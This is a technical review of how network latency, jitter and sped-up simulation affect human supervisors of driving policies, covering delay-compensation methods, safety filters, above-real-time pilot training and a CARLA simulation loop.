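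Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested still longer delays, with 25 people who had to help a simulated car past obstacles such as roadworks and a faulty railway crossing. Adding 100 or 300 ms increased the drivers' workload but affected their driving only modestly. With good video, average speed at the longest delay was within 2 km/h of speed in the best condition, but even the best condition had a latency of 413 ms. If most of the drop in speed occurs as latency rises to 400 ms, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, it would not have shown up in this experiment.

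Kamtam and colleagues quote a common rule of thumb that a delay below 170 ms has little effect, drivers can adapt to a delay below 300 ms, and driving is almost impossible above 700 ms. The Munich participants could still drive with a delay of about 700 ms, so these limits depend on the task. Harder tasks are the better guide for supervision, because a supervisor takes over when something has already gone wrong, which is more like swerving between pylons than driving normally through town.

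According to Kamtam and colleagues, many operators stop steering continuously at delays of a second or more. They give a short command, wait to see its effect, and then give the next. This "move-and-wait" method is reasonable for a slow robot, but in traffic it means stopping repeatedly in the road, and it does not help in the first second after an operator takes over a car at 50 km/h.

### Is jitter worse than a long delay?

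A delay that keeps changing may be harder to handle than a longer, constant one. *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (Liu, Kwak and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which eleven people drove a one-tenth-scale car around a winding track using video from its cameras. One condition imitated a 4G network the researchers had measured during a 22-mile drive, with random delays averaging about 95 ms. In another, every frame was 358 ms late, the longest delay they had measured.

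Drivers did better with a long, constant delay than with random delays that averaged less than a third as long. Compared with driving without added delay, the constant delay made laps take 1.5 times as long and doubled the number of times the car crossed the lane markings. The random delays doubled lap times and tripled the crossings. With the random delays, drivers could not tell whether a command had taken effect or where the car really was. Some began to stop and go, which earlier research had found only with constant delays of more than a second.

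Variable latency did not consistently make driving worse in Neumeier and colleagues' study of 28 participants. Ji and colleagues offer a possible explanation in their work on curvy roads. In their test, a computer-controlled car crossed a simulated car park with an average delay of 0.46 seconds. Two different random sequences of delays produced almost the same path at speeds up to 3 m/s, but very different paths when the car was allowed to reach 6 m/s. On a better connection that lost few data packets, random delays had much the same effect as a constant delay with the same average.

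Jitter therefore seems to matter most when the variation is large and the car is moving fast enough to travel some way before the next usable command. Liu and colleagues' scale-car experiment may exaggerate the problem, because its track had sharper curves than ordinary streets. But its random delays were drawn from a mathematical distribution and did not include the multi-second bursts recorded on 5G in the Minneapolis tests. A supervisor cannot compensate for such a burst by steering carefully, because they have no recent picture for several seconds.

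### Do operators learn to cope?

People adapt to a constant delay. On their first laps with the 358 ms delay, Liu and colleagues' participants drove fast and made many errors. They then slowed down, and eventually took only slightly longer per lap than without delay and made few extra errors. With random delays, lap times and errors stayed high throughout.

Professional remote drivers describe a much longer adjustment to latency. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 of them at five companies and interviewed four for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* Some felt they had adapted to latency after one or two drives, others after six to eight weeks. One said it took up to six months "until your brain is fully re-programmed". Latency was still the largest challenge they reported. Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than working as a safety driver in the car, and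 none found it less stressful.

This is good evidence that trained people can drive remotely on public roads, but weaker evidence that they overcome the effects of delay. The drivers judged their own adaptation, and anyone who never adapted had probably left the job. They also adapted partly by avoiding difficult conditions. They said they always drove more defensively than they would in the car, and normally at less than 35 mph. *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* also compared remote and ordinary driving. Its remote drivers went more slowly too, but they still reversed their steering more often, turned the wheel further and strayed more from the lane. Latency may not explain all of that, because remote drivers also cannot feel the car move.

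Hardin and colleagues did not question any remote supervisors, who have fewer ways to adapt to delay than remote drivers do. A remote driver can choose a speed that suits the delay before anything goes wrong, but a supervisor takes over at whatever speed the policy has chosen. Braking helps, but the brake command is also delayed.

Supervisors also get less practice than remote drivers. The interviewees considered daily driving essential for keeping up their skill, while a supervisor may watch for an hour and then drive for five seconds. As the policy improves, interventions become rarer. The remote drivers said they had to drive for between a few minutes and an hour before they felt immersed, and one could not imagine wanting to swap drivers while the car was moving, because it takes time to get one's bearings. A supervisor takes over a moving car at every intervention. Watching the road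 beforehand helps the supervisor get their bearings, but it doesn't give them a feel for the delay between turning the wheel and the car responding.

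## Can the delay be compensated before it reaches the vehicle?

Software can hide much of the delay from someone who is already steering, by predicting where the car will be or what the operator wants it to do. Prediction helps far less if a supervisor has not yet noticed the problem.

### Showing where the car will be

A predictive display draws an outline of the car at the position it should have reached when the operator's next command takes effect. The operator's computer starts from the last position it received and runs a model of the car forward, using the age of that position and the commands the operator has sent since. The operator then steers the outline instead of the car in the delayed video.

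Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, used a common version called a Smith predictor:

predicted position = last position received + (model's position now − model's position one round trip ago)

The part in brackets is the model's estimate of how far the car moves during the delay. If the model is accurate, the outline responds as soon as the operator turns the wheel. The car still responds late because the command has to travel to it, but the operator no longer overcorrects based on an old picture.

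The gains depend on how much harm the delay does. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) summarises a simulation by Brudnak, in which a 500 ms delay cut speed by 30% and raised path deviation by 148%. Adding a predictive display raised speed by 29% and cut deviation by 35%. These figures imply that speed recovered to about 90% of its no-delay level, while deviation remained about 60% above its no-delay level. With a 700 ms delay, Dybvik and colleagues found a 20% improvement in a task that involved manoeuvring a vehicle into a marked zone.

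The 2025 paper's experiment found no benefit from the display. Its 29 participants drove through a simulated town with pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and cars to overtake. They did not drive measurably worse with a 150 ms delay than with a 50 ms delay, so there was little impairment for the display to correct.

Another approach reshapes the whole of each delayed video frame to show the road from the car's predicted position. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*. People who drove a real vehicle this way at 10 km/h over 4G, with network delays of 70 to 150 ms, strayed less from their path. But reshaping changes only the viewpoint, so a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb since the camera captured the frame will still appear on the pavement.

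A model that generates video could in principle predict the pedestrian's movement too. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated driving, without adapting them to the task. At 15 frames a second, a model has 67 ms to produce each frame, but the fastest took 1.3 seconds and the most accurate took about 3. One model's predictions drifted most noticeably around moving vehicles and pedestrians, which a supervisor most needs to see correctly. Faster hardware and specialised training could close much of the speed gap. However, the study did not compare the predictions with simply repeating the last frame, or test them with human drivers, so it is unclear whether even the best predictions would help.

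### Sending positions instead of steering

In successive reference pose tracking, the operator's station sends the car a series of places to reach, and the car does its own steering. A pose is a position plus a heading. The operator uses an ordinary steering wheel to move an outline on the screen, and about 30 times a second the station sends the outline's pose to the car. In their *Vehicle Teleoperation* experiment, Prakash and colleagues placed the outline ahead of the car's last known position by:

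distance ahead = speed × (round-trip latency + 1 second)

At 22 km/h with a latency of 260 ms, the target pose is 7.7 metres ahead of the car. The car covers about 1.6 metres during the delay, so the pose is still one second of driving ahead when it reaches the car. A controller on the car then searches for the steering and acceleration that bring the car closest to the pose, within the limits of its tyres and steering motor. Because the controller measures the car's motion directly, it can correct for a gust of wind immediately, whereas an operator would see the gust's effect only after the video delay.

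Seventeen people drove a simulated track at about 22 km/h with roughly that latency. The table shows how much each condition reduced average sideways error compared with unassisted driving with the same delay.

| Part of track | No delay | Smith predictor | Reference poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 40% | 54% | 59% |
| Second corner | 47% | 59% | 62% |
| Double lane change | 61% | 71% | 72% |
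| Wet corner | 62% | 50% | 74% |
| Strong crosswind | 56% | 22% | 66% |
| Slalom | 77% | 72% | 84% |

The Smith predictor did worst in the crosswind because its model did not include wind. Reference poses beat even driving with no delay, so compensating for the delay cannot explain all of their advantage. Some of it likely came from speed, since the onboard controller slowed the car when the steering motor could not keep up, whereas cruise control held the car near 22 km/h in the no-delay condition. Slowing down also helped drivers avoid sudden obstacles, such as cargo fallen from a truck. With reference poses, they stayed at least as far from the obstacles as they did with no delay, but took longer.

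The method also worked on a real car. *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports tests in which four people drove at 10 km/h over public 5G, with a round-trip latency of about 206 ms. Reference poses reduced the error by up to 66%, while a Smith predictor made no significant difference. All four drivers used direct steering first, then the Smith predictor, then reference poses. Practice would favour the last method, although the paper calls this order conservative. The paper's better argument is that practice did not visibly help the Smith predictor, which came second.

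Tests with simulated drivers cover a wider range of conditions. *Performance of Successive Reference Pose Tracking vs Smith Predictor Approach* (Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni, 2023) tested latencies of 250 to 350 ms at speeds of 14 to 26 km/h. With reference poses, the error was about the same with and without the delay, though at the highest speed the slalom took 25% longer than with the Smith predictor. The simulated drivers could not adapt to delay as people do, which probably made the other methods look worse. In a further simulation, reported in *Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni, 2023), the car could follow the poses without GPS. Motion, wheel-speed and steering sensors were enough, because the car mainly has to measure how far it has moved during the delay.

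### Putting a neural network in between

A neural network on the car can also predict the operator's intended path from ordinary driving commands. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, trained one on simulated drives by six volunteers. Its inputs are the last two seconds of commands and vehicle motion, along with a laser scan of the road. The car discards the part of the predicted path that it should already have covered during the delay and follows the rest. The predicted position one second ahead was off by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 1.04 metres for a simple formula that assumed constant turning and acceleration.

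Nine people then drove a simulated car with delays of 200 to 1,000 ms, and the analysis used eight of them. The researchers measured the share of the harm from delay that the network removed, averaged over path deviation, lap time and steering effort:

| Delay (ms) | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|
| 400 | 30% |
| 600 | 49% |
| 800 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 27% |

At 200 ms, the compensation made driving slightly worse, because people could already cope with the delay and the network's prediction errors added to their own. At the longest delays, the benefit shrank because the network had to predict further ahead. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) describes a later version that also uses the operator's eye movements.

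In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026), the operator's commands define a path and speed, which a controller on the car follows. A neural network learns during the drive how wind, slopes and tyre behaviour push the car off course, and adds a correction. The link between operator and car encodes its signals to keep the delay from feeding oscillations.

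They prove that, under certain assumptions about the operator and the network, the car will stay within a fixed distance of the commanded path, however long the delay. But the commands that define this path have already arrived late. If the operator began to steer too late to miss a van, a car that followed the commands perfectly would still hit it.

Ding and Eskandarian first tested the system with a program as the operator. In wind and on a slope at 60 km/h, the largest speed error grew from 1.6 km/h with the usual command delay of about 60 ms to 2.6 km/h at 500 ms. They then had people drive a one-tenth-scale car over 4G, with about 300 ms of video delay and up to 500 ms of command delay. Outdoors at 2 metres per second, the largest speed error at the longest delay was 0.6 metres per second with the system and 1.3 without. In lane changes at 1.2 metres per second without steering help,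 a wheel finished as much as 0.15 metres over the lane border. With help, it always finished at least 0.2 metres inside. The small car was driven at walking speeds, and the comparison does not separate the network's contribution from that of the rest of the controller.

### Changing a command as little as safety allows

A safety filter is a program on the car that checks each command before the car executes it. In its simplest form, it solves an optimisation problem:

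choose u to minimise (u − û)², subject to: rate of change of h + γh ≥ 0

Here û is the command the operator is thought to want now, and u is the command the car will execute. The safety margin, h, is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The constant γ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If û meets the constraint, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter picks the command closest to û that does.

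Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, and is 15 metres from a stopped van. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop, so the distance to spare, h, is 5 metres. With γ at 1 per second, the constraint requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². The filter therefore brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the supervisor is holding the speed steady, and changes nothing if the supervisor is already braking at 4 m/s².

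Delay complicates this because the command that reaches the car is old. In *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore first estimate the operator's current command, û. Their estimator extends the recent trend in the incoming commands and corrects itself by comparing each new command with its earlier estimate. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024) made this kind of estimator less likely to overshoot when a signal peaks. On recordings of people driving a real car, their method cut the prediction error by nearly 25% compared with earlier work. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) analyses filters with a built-in predictor mathematically.

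Even a good estimator cannot predict a sudden action. If a supervisor brakes suddenly, the earlier commands show no trend to extrapolate, so the car has no sign of the braking until the command arrives. The estimator is therefore least useful at the start of an emergency takeover.

The filter that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built controls both throttle and steering, and engineers can set which one it changes more readily. In one simulation, a driver held full throttle behind a slow vehicle and did not steer. The filter braked when its settings heavily penalized steering changes, and steered around the vehicle when they penalized steering and throttle changes equally. Without a correction for errors in the filter's engine model, the safety margin fell below the limit.

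The researchers then put a human driver in a simulator with traffic and a constant command delay of 200 ms, but no camera delay. In the drive they describe, a warning sounded and the driver took over about 0.2 seconds later but braked late, so the filter braked first. This shows the filter can work with a human driver. But the paper does not report crash rates with and without the filter, so the size of the gain is unknown.

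### What compensation cannot recover

In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its policy fails to steer around a van 30 metres ahead. Without the half-second of latency, the remote supervisor could have braked in time, but the car would still have covered 16 metres while they reacted. If the supervisor took 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in the literature, the car would hit the van even with no latency.

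Most of these methods also depend on the operator's commands, and a supervisor who is only watching gives none. Before a takeover, a predictive display would have to predict what the policy will do next, which is what the supervisor is trying to judge. The car could send the policy's planned path with the video, but this would help only if the policy then followed it. The path predictor has a similar problem for the first two seconds of a takeover, because at least some of the driving history it relies on would come from the policy.

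Other road users are harder to predict than the car. If a cyclist swerves after the camera captures a frame, modelling the car won't reveal it. The 2025 experiment included pedestrians, but its delay was only 150 ms, so it doesn't show whether a predictive display would help when the delay is long and someone does something unexpected.

Long bursts of latency also limit compensation. The path predictor lost effectiveness beyond 600 ms, and the real car's pose controller planned only 0.8 seconds ahead. The 4-second delays recorded in Minneapolis far exceed both. Prakash and colleagues excluded such dropouts from their 2023 comparison and suggested handling them separately, for example with an emergency stop or a second internet connection.

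A safety filter is the exception, because it runs on the car and can brake before the supervisor notices anything. However, it needs data on where the hazards are. If the policy steers toward the van because the car's sensors missed it, a filter that relies on the same sensors will probably miss it too.

### Which action should the policy learn?

When a filter changes a command, the training record contains two actions for the same moment. In the example above, the supervisor requested a steady speed, but the car braked at 2.5 metres per second squared. A policy that copies the request learns to keep driving towards the van, while one that copies the executed action learns to brake. In the second case, however, the policy is learning from the filter, which changes a command only when the constraint requires it. If the filter's settings make it swerve where a person would brake, the policy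 will also learn to swerve.

The supervisor's request also responds to an old image, while the executed action suits the car's situation when it was carried out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accounted for this by matching each command that reached the car with the car's state one full round trip earlier. With reference poses, the two actions also differ in kind, because the supervisor requests a position and the controller chooses a steering angle.

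Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice when a filter changes the policy's actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, which estimates how good an action is, on the executed action. Otherwise the critic would attribute outcomes to actions that were never executed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes storing the filter's safe action in place of the policy's proposal, as if the filter were an expert. It warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

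*FAITH* (2026) instead updates the policy using the action it proposed, even though the robot executes the filter's action. This is consistent if the filter is treated as part of the environment, because the outcome followed from the proposal. But what the policy learns then holds only while the filter stays the same. If engineers remove or retune it, a proposal that used to end in gentle braking may end in a crash.

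The choice also affects how reliable the supervisor appears. A log of executed actions alone would show the car braking for the van, but not that the supervisor never asked it to. To measure human oversight, researchers need both the action the supervisor requested and the action the car executed, along with the time of the image the supervisor was looking at.

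## What changes when the simulation runs faster than real time?

The main reason to speed up a supervised simulation is to save the supervisor's time, because a person can watch far less driving than a computer can simulate. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) taught a program to steer in a commercial racing game that they could run only at normal speed. Two hours of human driving gave them about 70,000 examples, and the trial-and-error learning that followed also had to run in real time.

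Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give a formula for the human time in *Trial without Error*, a study in which a person watched programs learn Atari games and blocked any move that the researchers had defined as catastrophic:

human time = time per judgement × number of situations judged

In the game Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds on average. The researchers collected 120 examples of the forbidden move, which came up once in every 166 situations, so the work took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. A program that had already learned to avoid the move would have attempted it about once in 100,000 situations, so collecting 120 examples from it would have taken about 110 days.

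As a driving policy improves, a supervisor needs more time to see the same number of dangerous mistakes. If the policy makes one per hour, the supervisor sees 120 in 120 hours. If it improves to one every ten hours, seeing 120 takes 1,200 hours, or 400 hours at a speedup factor (k) of 3.

Speedup leaves less time for each judgement, but a person still needs just as long to make one. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down while the human was watching, and returned to full speed only when a second program, trained on the human's decisions, had taken over the blocking. They put the fastest human judgement at about 0.1 seconds. A driving policy that acts 20 times a second allows only 0.05 seconds per action even in real time (k = 1), so its supervisor has to judge stretches of driving rather than single actions. At k = 3, each stretch lasts a third as long.

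### How far does the car travel before it responds?

If a supervisor has a reaction time r and a round-trip latency L, both in wall-clock seconds, speedup multiplies both. The effective delay, in simulated seconds, is therefore:

D = k(r + L)

This version applies when the latency comes from real equipment, such as a network between the supervisor and the simulator. An experimenter can instead hold images and commands back for a fixed amount of simulated time. Speedup then multiplies only the reaction time:

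D = kr + L

The table shows both versions for a car at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.0 second and a latency of 0.3 seconds.

| Speedup factor | Latency fixed in wall-clock time | Latency fixed in simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 s, 18 m | 1.3 s, 18 m |
| 2 | 2.6 s, 36 m | 2.3 s, 32 m |
| 3 | 3.9 s, 54 m | 3.3 s, 46 m |

If the policy fails to steer around a van 30 metres ahead, the car at k = 1 is 12 metres from the van when it responds to the supervisor's command, which is about the distance it needs to stop under hard braking. At k = 2, the car in both versions hits the van before the command takes effect.

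Doubling the simulation speed delays the first response as much as adding 1.3 seconds of latency at normal speed, which would bring the same supervisor's latency to 1.6 seconds and the effective delay to 2.6 seconds. Even if faster equipment eliminated latency, the effective delay would be kr, so whenever k is above 1.3 the simulated supervisor would respond later than the real remote supervisor, whose delay is 1.3 seconds.

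Slowing the car down doesn't solve the problem either. At 25 km/h and k = 2, the car again travels 18 metres before responding, but it covers no more road per hour of supervision than it did at 50 km/h and k = 1.

The formulas count delay only from the moment the error becomes visible. A car drifting slowly out of its lane may take two simulated seconds to look wrong, and speedup does not lengthen that part of the delay. The formulas also treat reaction time as constant, but a hurried supervisor may react more slowly because there is more to follow. The supervisor may also react faster but control the car less well, as described earlier for drivers who take over under time pressure.

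### Why is speedup more than extra latency?

With added latency, a supervisor sees the road late but at its normal pace, while speedup also brings events closer together. If the policy does something questionable once a minute, the supervisor at k = 3 has to assess a new case every 20 seconds, and a cyclist who would take three seconds to cross the road crosses in one. Two problems that a supervisor could have handled one after the other may now overlap.

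Speedup also makes steering coarser. If a person can make two deliberate corrections per wall-clock second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between corrections at k = 1 and 21 metres at k = 3. With this speedup, each correction also lasts three times as long in simulated time, so a slightly excessive one takes the car much further off course. Added latency alone delays each correction but still allows two per simulated second.

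*Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) describes coarse steering of this kind in people who drove one-tenth-scale cars with a gamepad. An experienced driver could use a range of steering angles at low speeds, but at high speeds the commands were rushed and mostly extreme. This was partly because the gamepad's stick was small and faster driving requires sharper steering, but the researchers thought that human reaction time and imprecise movements exaggerated the effect.

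In a simulation at k = 2, all of the car's movements appear twice as fast, which is different from the car driving at twice the speed. Crane, Guckenberger and colleagues (1997) warn against confusing the two for aircraft in *Above Real-Time Training Applied to Air Combat Skills*. A real aircraft that doubles its speed turns half as quickly at the same bank angle, whereas an aircraft in a simulator at k = 2 appears to fly and turn twice as quickly.

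For cars, the difference is in braking distance. With the supervisor described above, a real car at 100 km/h and a simulated car at 50 km/h and k = 2 both travel 36 metres before responding. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the real car then needs about 48 metres to stop, while the simulated one still needs 12. A sped-up simulation therefore shortens the time to think as much as a faster car would, but it doesn't lengthen the braking distance, so failures at k = 2 are a poor estimate of failures on a motorway.

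### Pilots who trained on a fast clock

The best evidence on how people cope with a sped-up simulation comes from flight training. NASA test pilots used to report that real flights felt faster than the simulator, however much they had practised. In 1973 Jack Kolf of NASA described an experiment in which his team ran the simulator for the M2-F3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, at 1.5 times normal speed. All three of the aircraft's pilots thought this felt more like a real flight. The aircraft's flight programme had ended, so nobody could test whether the practice improved their flying.

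Crane and colleagues reproduce Kolf's memo along with a 1976 paper by Robert Hoey, a NASA test engineer, about pilots who flew an unmanned, scaled-down F-15 by radio from a cockpit on the ground. About 70% of their simulator practice was at normal speed, and the last 30% at 1.4 times normal speed. The four pilots Hoey interviewed said the faster practice made them feel less rushed and more confident in flight, but they had used it for nearly every flight and so had little to compare it with.

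Hoey also reported that the pilots' heart rates rose about as high during these remote flights as when they flew research aircraft from on board, but stayed low in the simulator. He attributed the difference to anxiety about being responsible for the flight. A remote supervisor of a real car would presumably feel some of that pressure, while a supervisor in a simulator would not. Speeding up the simulation might replace some of it, but also changes the task.

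Later researchers ran controlled experiments on "above real-time training", in which people practise on a sped-up simulator and then take a test at normal speed. Crane and colleagues ran three of these experiments with F-16 pilots and reviewed an earlier one on air traffic control. *Teaching high-performance skills using above-real-time training* covers tank gunnery. In *Effects of Self-Instructional Methods and Above Real Time Training (ARTT)*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2003) taught beginners to fly level turns.

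| Task | Participants | Training speed | Test at normal speed, compared with normal-speed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing aircraft turns by radar | university students | 20× | better |
| Tank gunnery | 25 novices | 1.6×, 2× or a mixture | better; best group scored about 50% higher |
| Radar tracking and interception | 14 F-16 pilots | 1.5× | no difference |
| In-flight emergencies | 12 F-16 pilots | normal, then 1.5× | faster with several emergencies, no difference with one |
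| Radar tracking | 24 student F-16 pilots | 1.5× | better on one of two scores |
| Level turns | 20 novices | 1.5×, then 2× | worse |

Some of the gains came with extra practice. In the air traffic experiment, the students at 20 times normal speed completed about 260 practice turns in four hours, compared with 32 for the others. The speedup also shortened a five-minute turn to 15 seconds, which made the movement on the radar screen easier to see. The student F-16 pilots who trained at 1.5 times normal speed completed 15 scenarios in about half an hour, while the others completed 10.

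Extra practice cannot explain the tank gunnery result, because everyone had the same number of trials. But the groups were very small, with 25 people divided among five training conditions. The emergency experiment also gave everyone the same number of practice runs. Pilots who did six of those runs at 1.5 times normal speed were later quicker to restart a failed engine, respond to a hydraulic failure and shoot down two enemy aircraft, but no quicker to respond to an overheating light.

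Those pilots already knew how to fly and had practised each task at normal speed first. The beginners in the level-turn experiment had flown only a few short familiarisation flights before the speed went up. They did ten training flights like everyone else, but had only 17.5 minutes at the controls instead of 30. In the test, they strayed further from the required altitude and bank angle. Ali and colleagues concluded that learners should switch to a faster simulation only after they have stopped improving at normal speed.

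Two other results make the case for faster training weaker than the table suggests. *Effects of Above Real Time Training (ARTT) On Individual Skills* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2001) reported that training at 1.5 times normal speed helped six teams of pilots and navigators. However, all six teams followed the same sequence of fast and normal flights, so they may simply have improved with practice. It also mentions a study from 2000 in which students who finished their training on a faster simulator did no better in the test than students who trained only at normal speed.

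### Worse during training, better afterwards

People's performance during speedup matters more for supervision than their skill afterwards, because a supervisor has to catch the policy's errors while the simulation is running fast.

In the F-16 experiments, radar tracking usually got worse while the simulator ran faster than real time. Experienced pilots coped with simple and moderately difficult scenarios at 1.5 times normal speed, but their scores fell in the difficult ones. Student pilots struggled from the start. In the first five scenarios, they averaged 74% for keeping track of the other aircraft, compared with 79% for the normal-speed group, and 75% for describing the scenario afterwards, compared with 83%. They improved with practice but stayed behind the normal-speed group until the test, when the simulator returned to normal speed.

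The radar task is a fairly close match for supervision. The students' aircraft flew on autopilot, and the students only had to work out from a screen what other aircraft were doing and which was the greatest threat. Unlike a supervisor, they did not have to take over and steer. Their scores cannot be converted into a rate of missed interventions. The pilots trained at only 1.5 times normal speed, so the results at k = 3 could be much worse.

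Supervisors may not notice that the speedup is affecting them. Crane and colleagues asked 13 of the students to judge the simulator's speed. Only two of the six who had trained at 1.5 times normal speed realised it had been running fast. Most participants in the Swedish latency experiments also failed to identify the delay. A supervisor's sense of being in control is therefore a poor guide to how fast the simulation should run.

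Speedup could still help train supervisors, especially those who will later watch a real car at normal speed. They could first learn the job at normal speed and then practise rare emergencies in a sped-up simulation, as NASA's remote pilots did. Hoey recorded an objection from an airline training expert, who said crews in an emergency already tend to react too fast and do the wrong thing. Training would therefore need to check for wrong actions as well as slow ones.

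### Can a policy use steering recorded at another speed?

The steering that was right at the speed of a recording can be wrong at another speed. Every driver turns the wheel slightly before a bend because the command takes time to have an effect. Tampuu and colleagues express how early the driver must decide as a distance:

distance before the turn = delay × speed

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a driver has to decide 2.1 metres before the turn at 25 km/h and 4.2 metres before it at 50 km/h. Between those two points, the camera shows nearly the same scene at both speeds, but the driver of the faster car should already have decided to turn. A policy that takes only single images as input cannot distinguish the two cases.

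The researchers tested this with one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre track. A steering program recorded training data at two speeds, with laps of about 24 and 15 seconds, so human skill could not affect the comparison. They then trained policies on data from one speed and counted collisions over ten laps at each speed.

| Policy | Trained on | Collisions at the trained speed | Collisions at the other speed |
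|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | slow driving | 0 | 10 |
| Single image | fast driving | 2 | 16 |
| Three images | slow driving | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | fast driving | 8 | 19 |

The policies trained on fast driving did badly even at the slower speed, which was supposedly easier. They turned too early and too sharply and hit the inside wall. The policies trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. Giving the policies three images in a row did not help. The images could in principle reveal the speed, but each policy had trained at only one speed, so its training never required it to tell speeds apart.

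In a separate test, the team compensated for the policy's computing delay by pairing each image with the steering command that a human had given slightly later. With a computing delay of 99 milliseconds, the fastest safe lap took 11.5 seconds without this correction and 8.1 seconds with a shift of 150 milliseconds. But the shift has to suit the delay, since a policy trained with the same shift could not complete a lap without a collision when the computing delay was only 24 milliseconds.

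### From a faster car to a faster clock

These results concern the car's speed, which does not change in simulated time when the simulation runs faster. The tyres and inertia behave as before, so the right moment to turn is the same at k = 1 and k = 2. If the simulator waits for the policy to compute each action and supplies images at fixed intervals of simulated time, the speedup does not directly affect the policy. The collisions in the table therefore give no reason to expect a policy trained at k = 2 to fail at k = 1.

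The supervisor can reintroduce the problem because they experience the faster clock. Suppose they learn to compensate for a latency of 0.3 wall-clock seconds by turning the wheel early, so that the car responds at the right place. At 50 km/h, when they turn the wheel, their screen shows the car 4.2 metres before that place at k = 1, and 8.3 metres before it at k = 2. If the training record pairs the command with that image, a policy without this latency will learn to turn too early, by twice the distance at k = 2. Pairing the executed command with the car's position at execution avoids this error. It does not help with unexpected hazards, because the supervisor cannot turn early for something they have not seen.

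The policy's computing time can also cause problems if the simulator does not wait for it. At k = 3, a policy that needs 24 milliseconds to compute an action responds 72 simulated milliseconds late. In the scale-car tests, the uncorrected policy could no longer drive safely at its training speed with a delay of 74 milliseconds. However, the added delay also made the policy act less often, and the exact limit would differ for a full-sized car. A similar problem can occur if the simulator sends images at fixed wall-clock intervals, because the scene then changes more between images. When Tampuu and colleagues imitated faster driving by removing every other image from slow recordings, the three-image policies' internal activity changed measurably.

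A simulator could avoid much of the harm by running fast only when little is happening. If 90% of the driving ran at k = 4 and the remaining 10% at k = 1, an hour of simulated driving would take 19.5 minutes to supervise. The supervisor would have normal reaction time during the risky 10%, provided that the simulator slowed down early enough for them to take in the situation. But software would have to recognise those moments in advance, and a policy error it failed to anticipate would reach the supervisor at four times normal speed. Saunders and colleagues consider a similar scheme, in which a program calls the human only when needed, and point out that the program must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

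## How are latency, speedup and human error built into a driving simulator?

To study remote supervision, an experimenter must be able to vary the delay in the supervisor's view of the road, the delay in commands reaching the car and the speed of simulated time, without changing how the car itself drives. The basic parts are a fixed physics step, a queue that delays images, another that delays commands, and a timer.

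### A fixed step and two queues

CARLA, the simulator Khalil and Kwon used for their latency tests, can advance its world by the same amount of simulated time at every step. CARLA's documentation page *Synchrony and time-step* recommends combining this with synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal from the experimenter's program before each step. When synchronous mode is off, the simulator runs as fast as it can, and a slow program may lose images or mix them up.

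One supervised drive then looks like this:

```
dt = 0.05          # simulated seconds per step
n_image = 4        # image delay, in steps
n_command = 2      # command delay, in steps

at each step t:
    store the camera image for step t
    show the supervisor the image from step t - n_image
    read the supervisor's controls and store the command
    human = the command stored at step t - n_command
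    if human includes a takeover: action = human
    otherwise:                    action = policy(image t)
    advance the physics by dt, using action
    log the image shown, the command given and the action executed
    wait until dt / k wall-clock seconds have passed since the last step
```

The image queue adds 0.2 seconds of simulated time and the command queue adds 0.1. The policy runs on the car, so it gets the newest image.

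The last line sets the speedup factor, k. At k = 3, the program runs 60 steps per wall-clock second instead of 20. Tripling the length of each step would also speed up simulated time threefold, but it would change the experiment. CARLA divides each step into smaller physics calculations, by default at most ten of 0.01 seconds each, which cannot cover a step of 0.15 seconds. The policy would also act only about seven times per simulated second.

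Some simulators have a built-in speed setting, which can have side effects. AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, has one called ClockSpeed. At higher settings, according to its documentation, an object may pass an obstacle without the simulator detecting a collision, which would make fast training look safer than it was. The driving simulator BeamNG keeps updating its control systems every 50 milliseconds but draws fewer frames. According to BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode*, a setting of 3 gives one frame per 150 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h then travels 2.1 metres between frames, compared with 0.7 metres at the normal rate.

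The timer can slow the simulation down but cannot run it faster than the computer allows. If the computer manages only 45 steps a second when the experimenter has asked for 60, k is 2.25 instead of 3, so the log should include wall-clock time as well as the step number. Training can cause longer pauses. The method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) updates the policy at every 0.2-second step. At k = 3, each cycle, including the update, would have to finish in 67 milliseconds. If it took longer in synchronous mode, the simulation would pause and the supervisor would get extra time to think. Running the updates on a separate processor, or between drives, avoids this.

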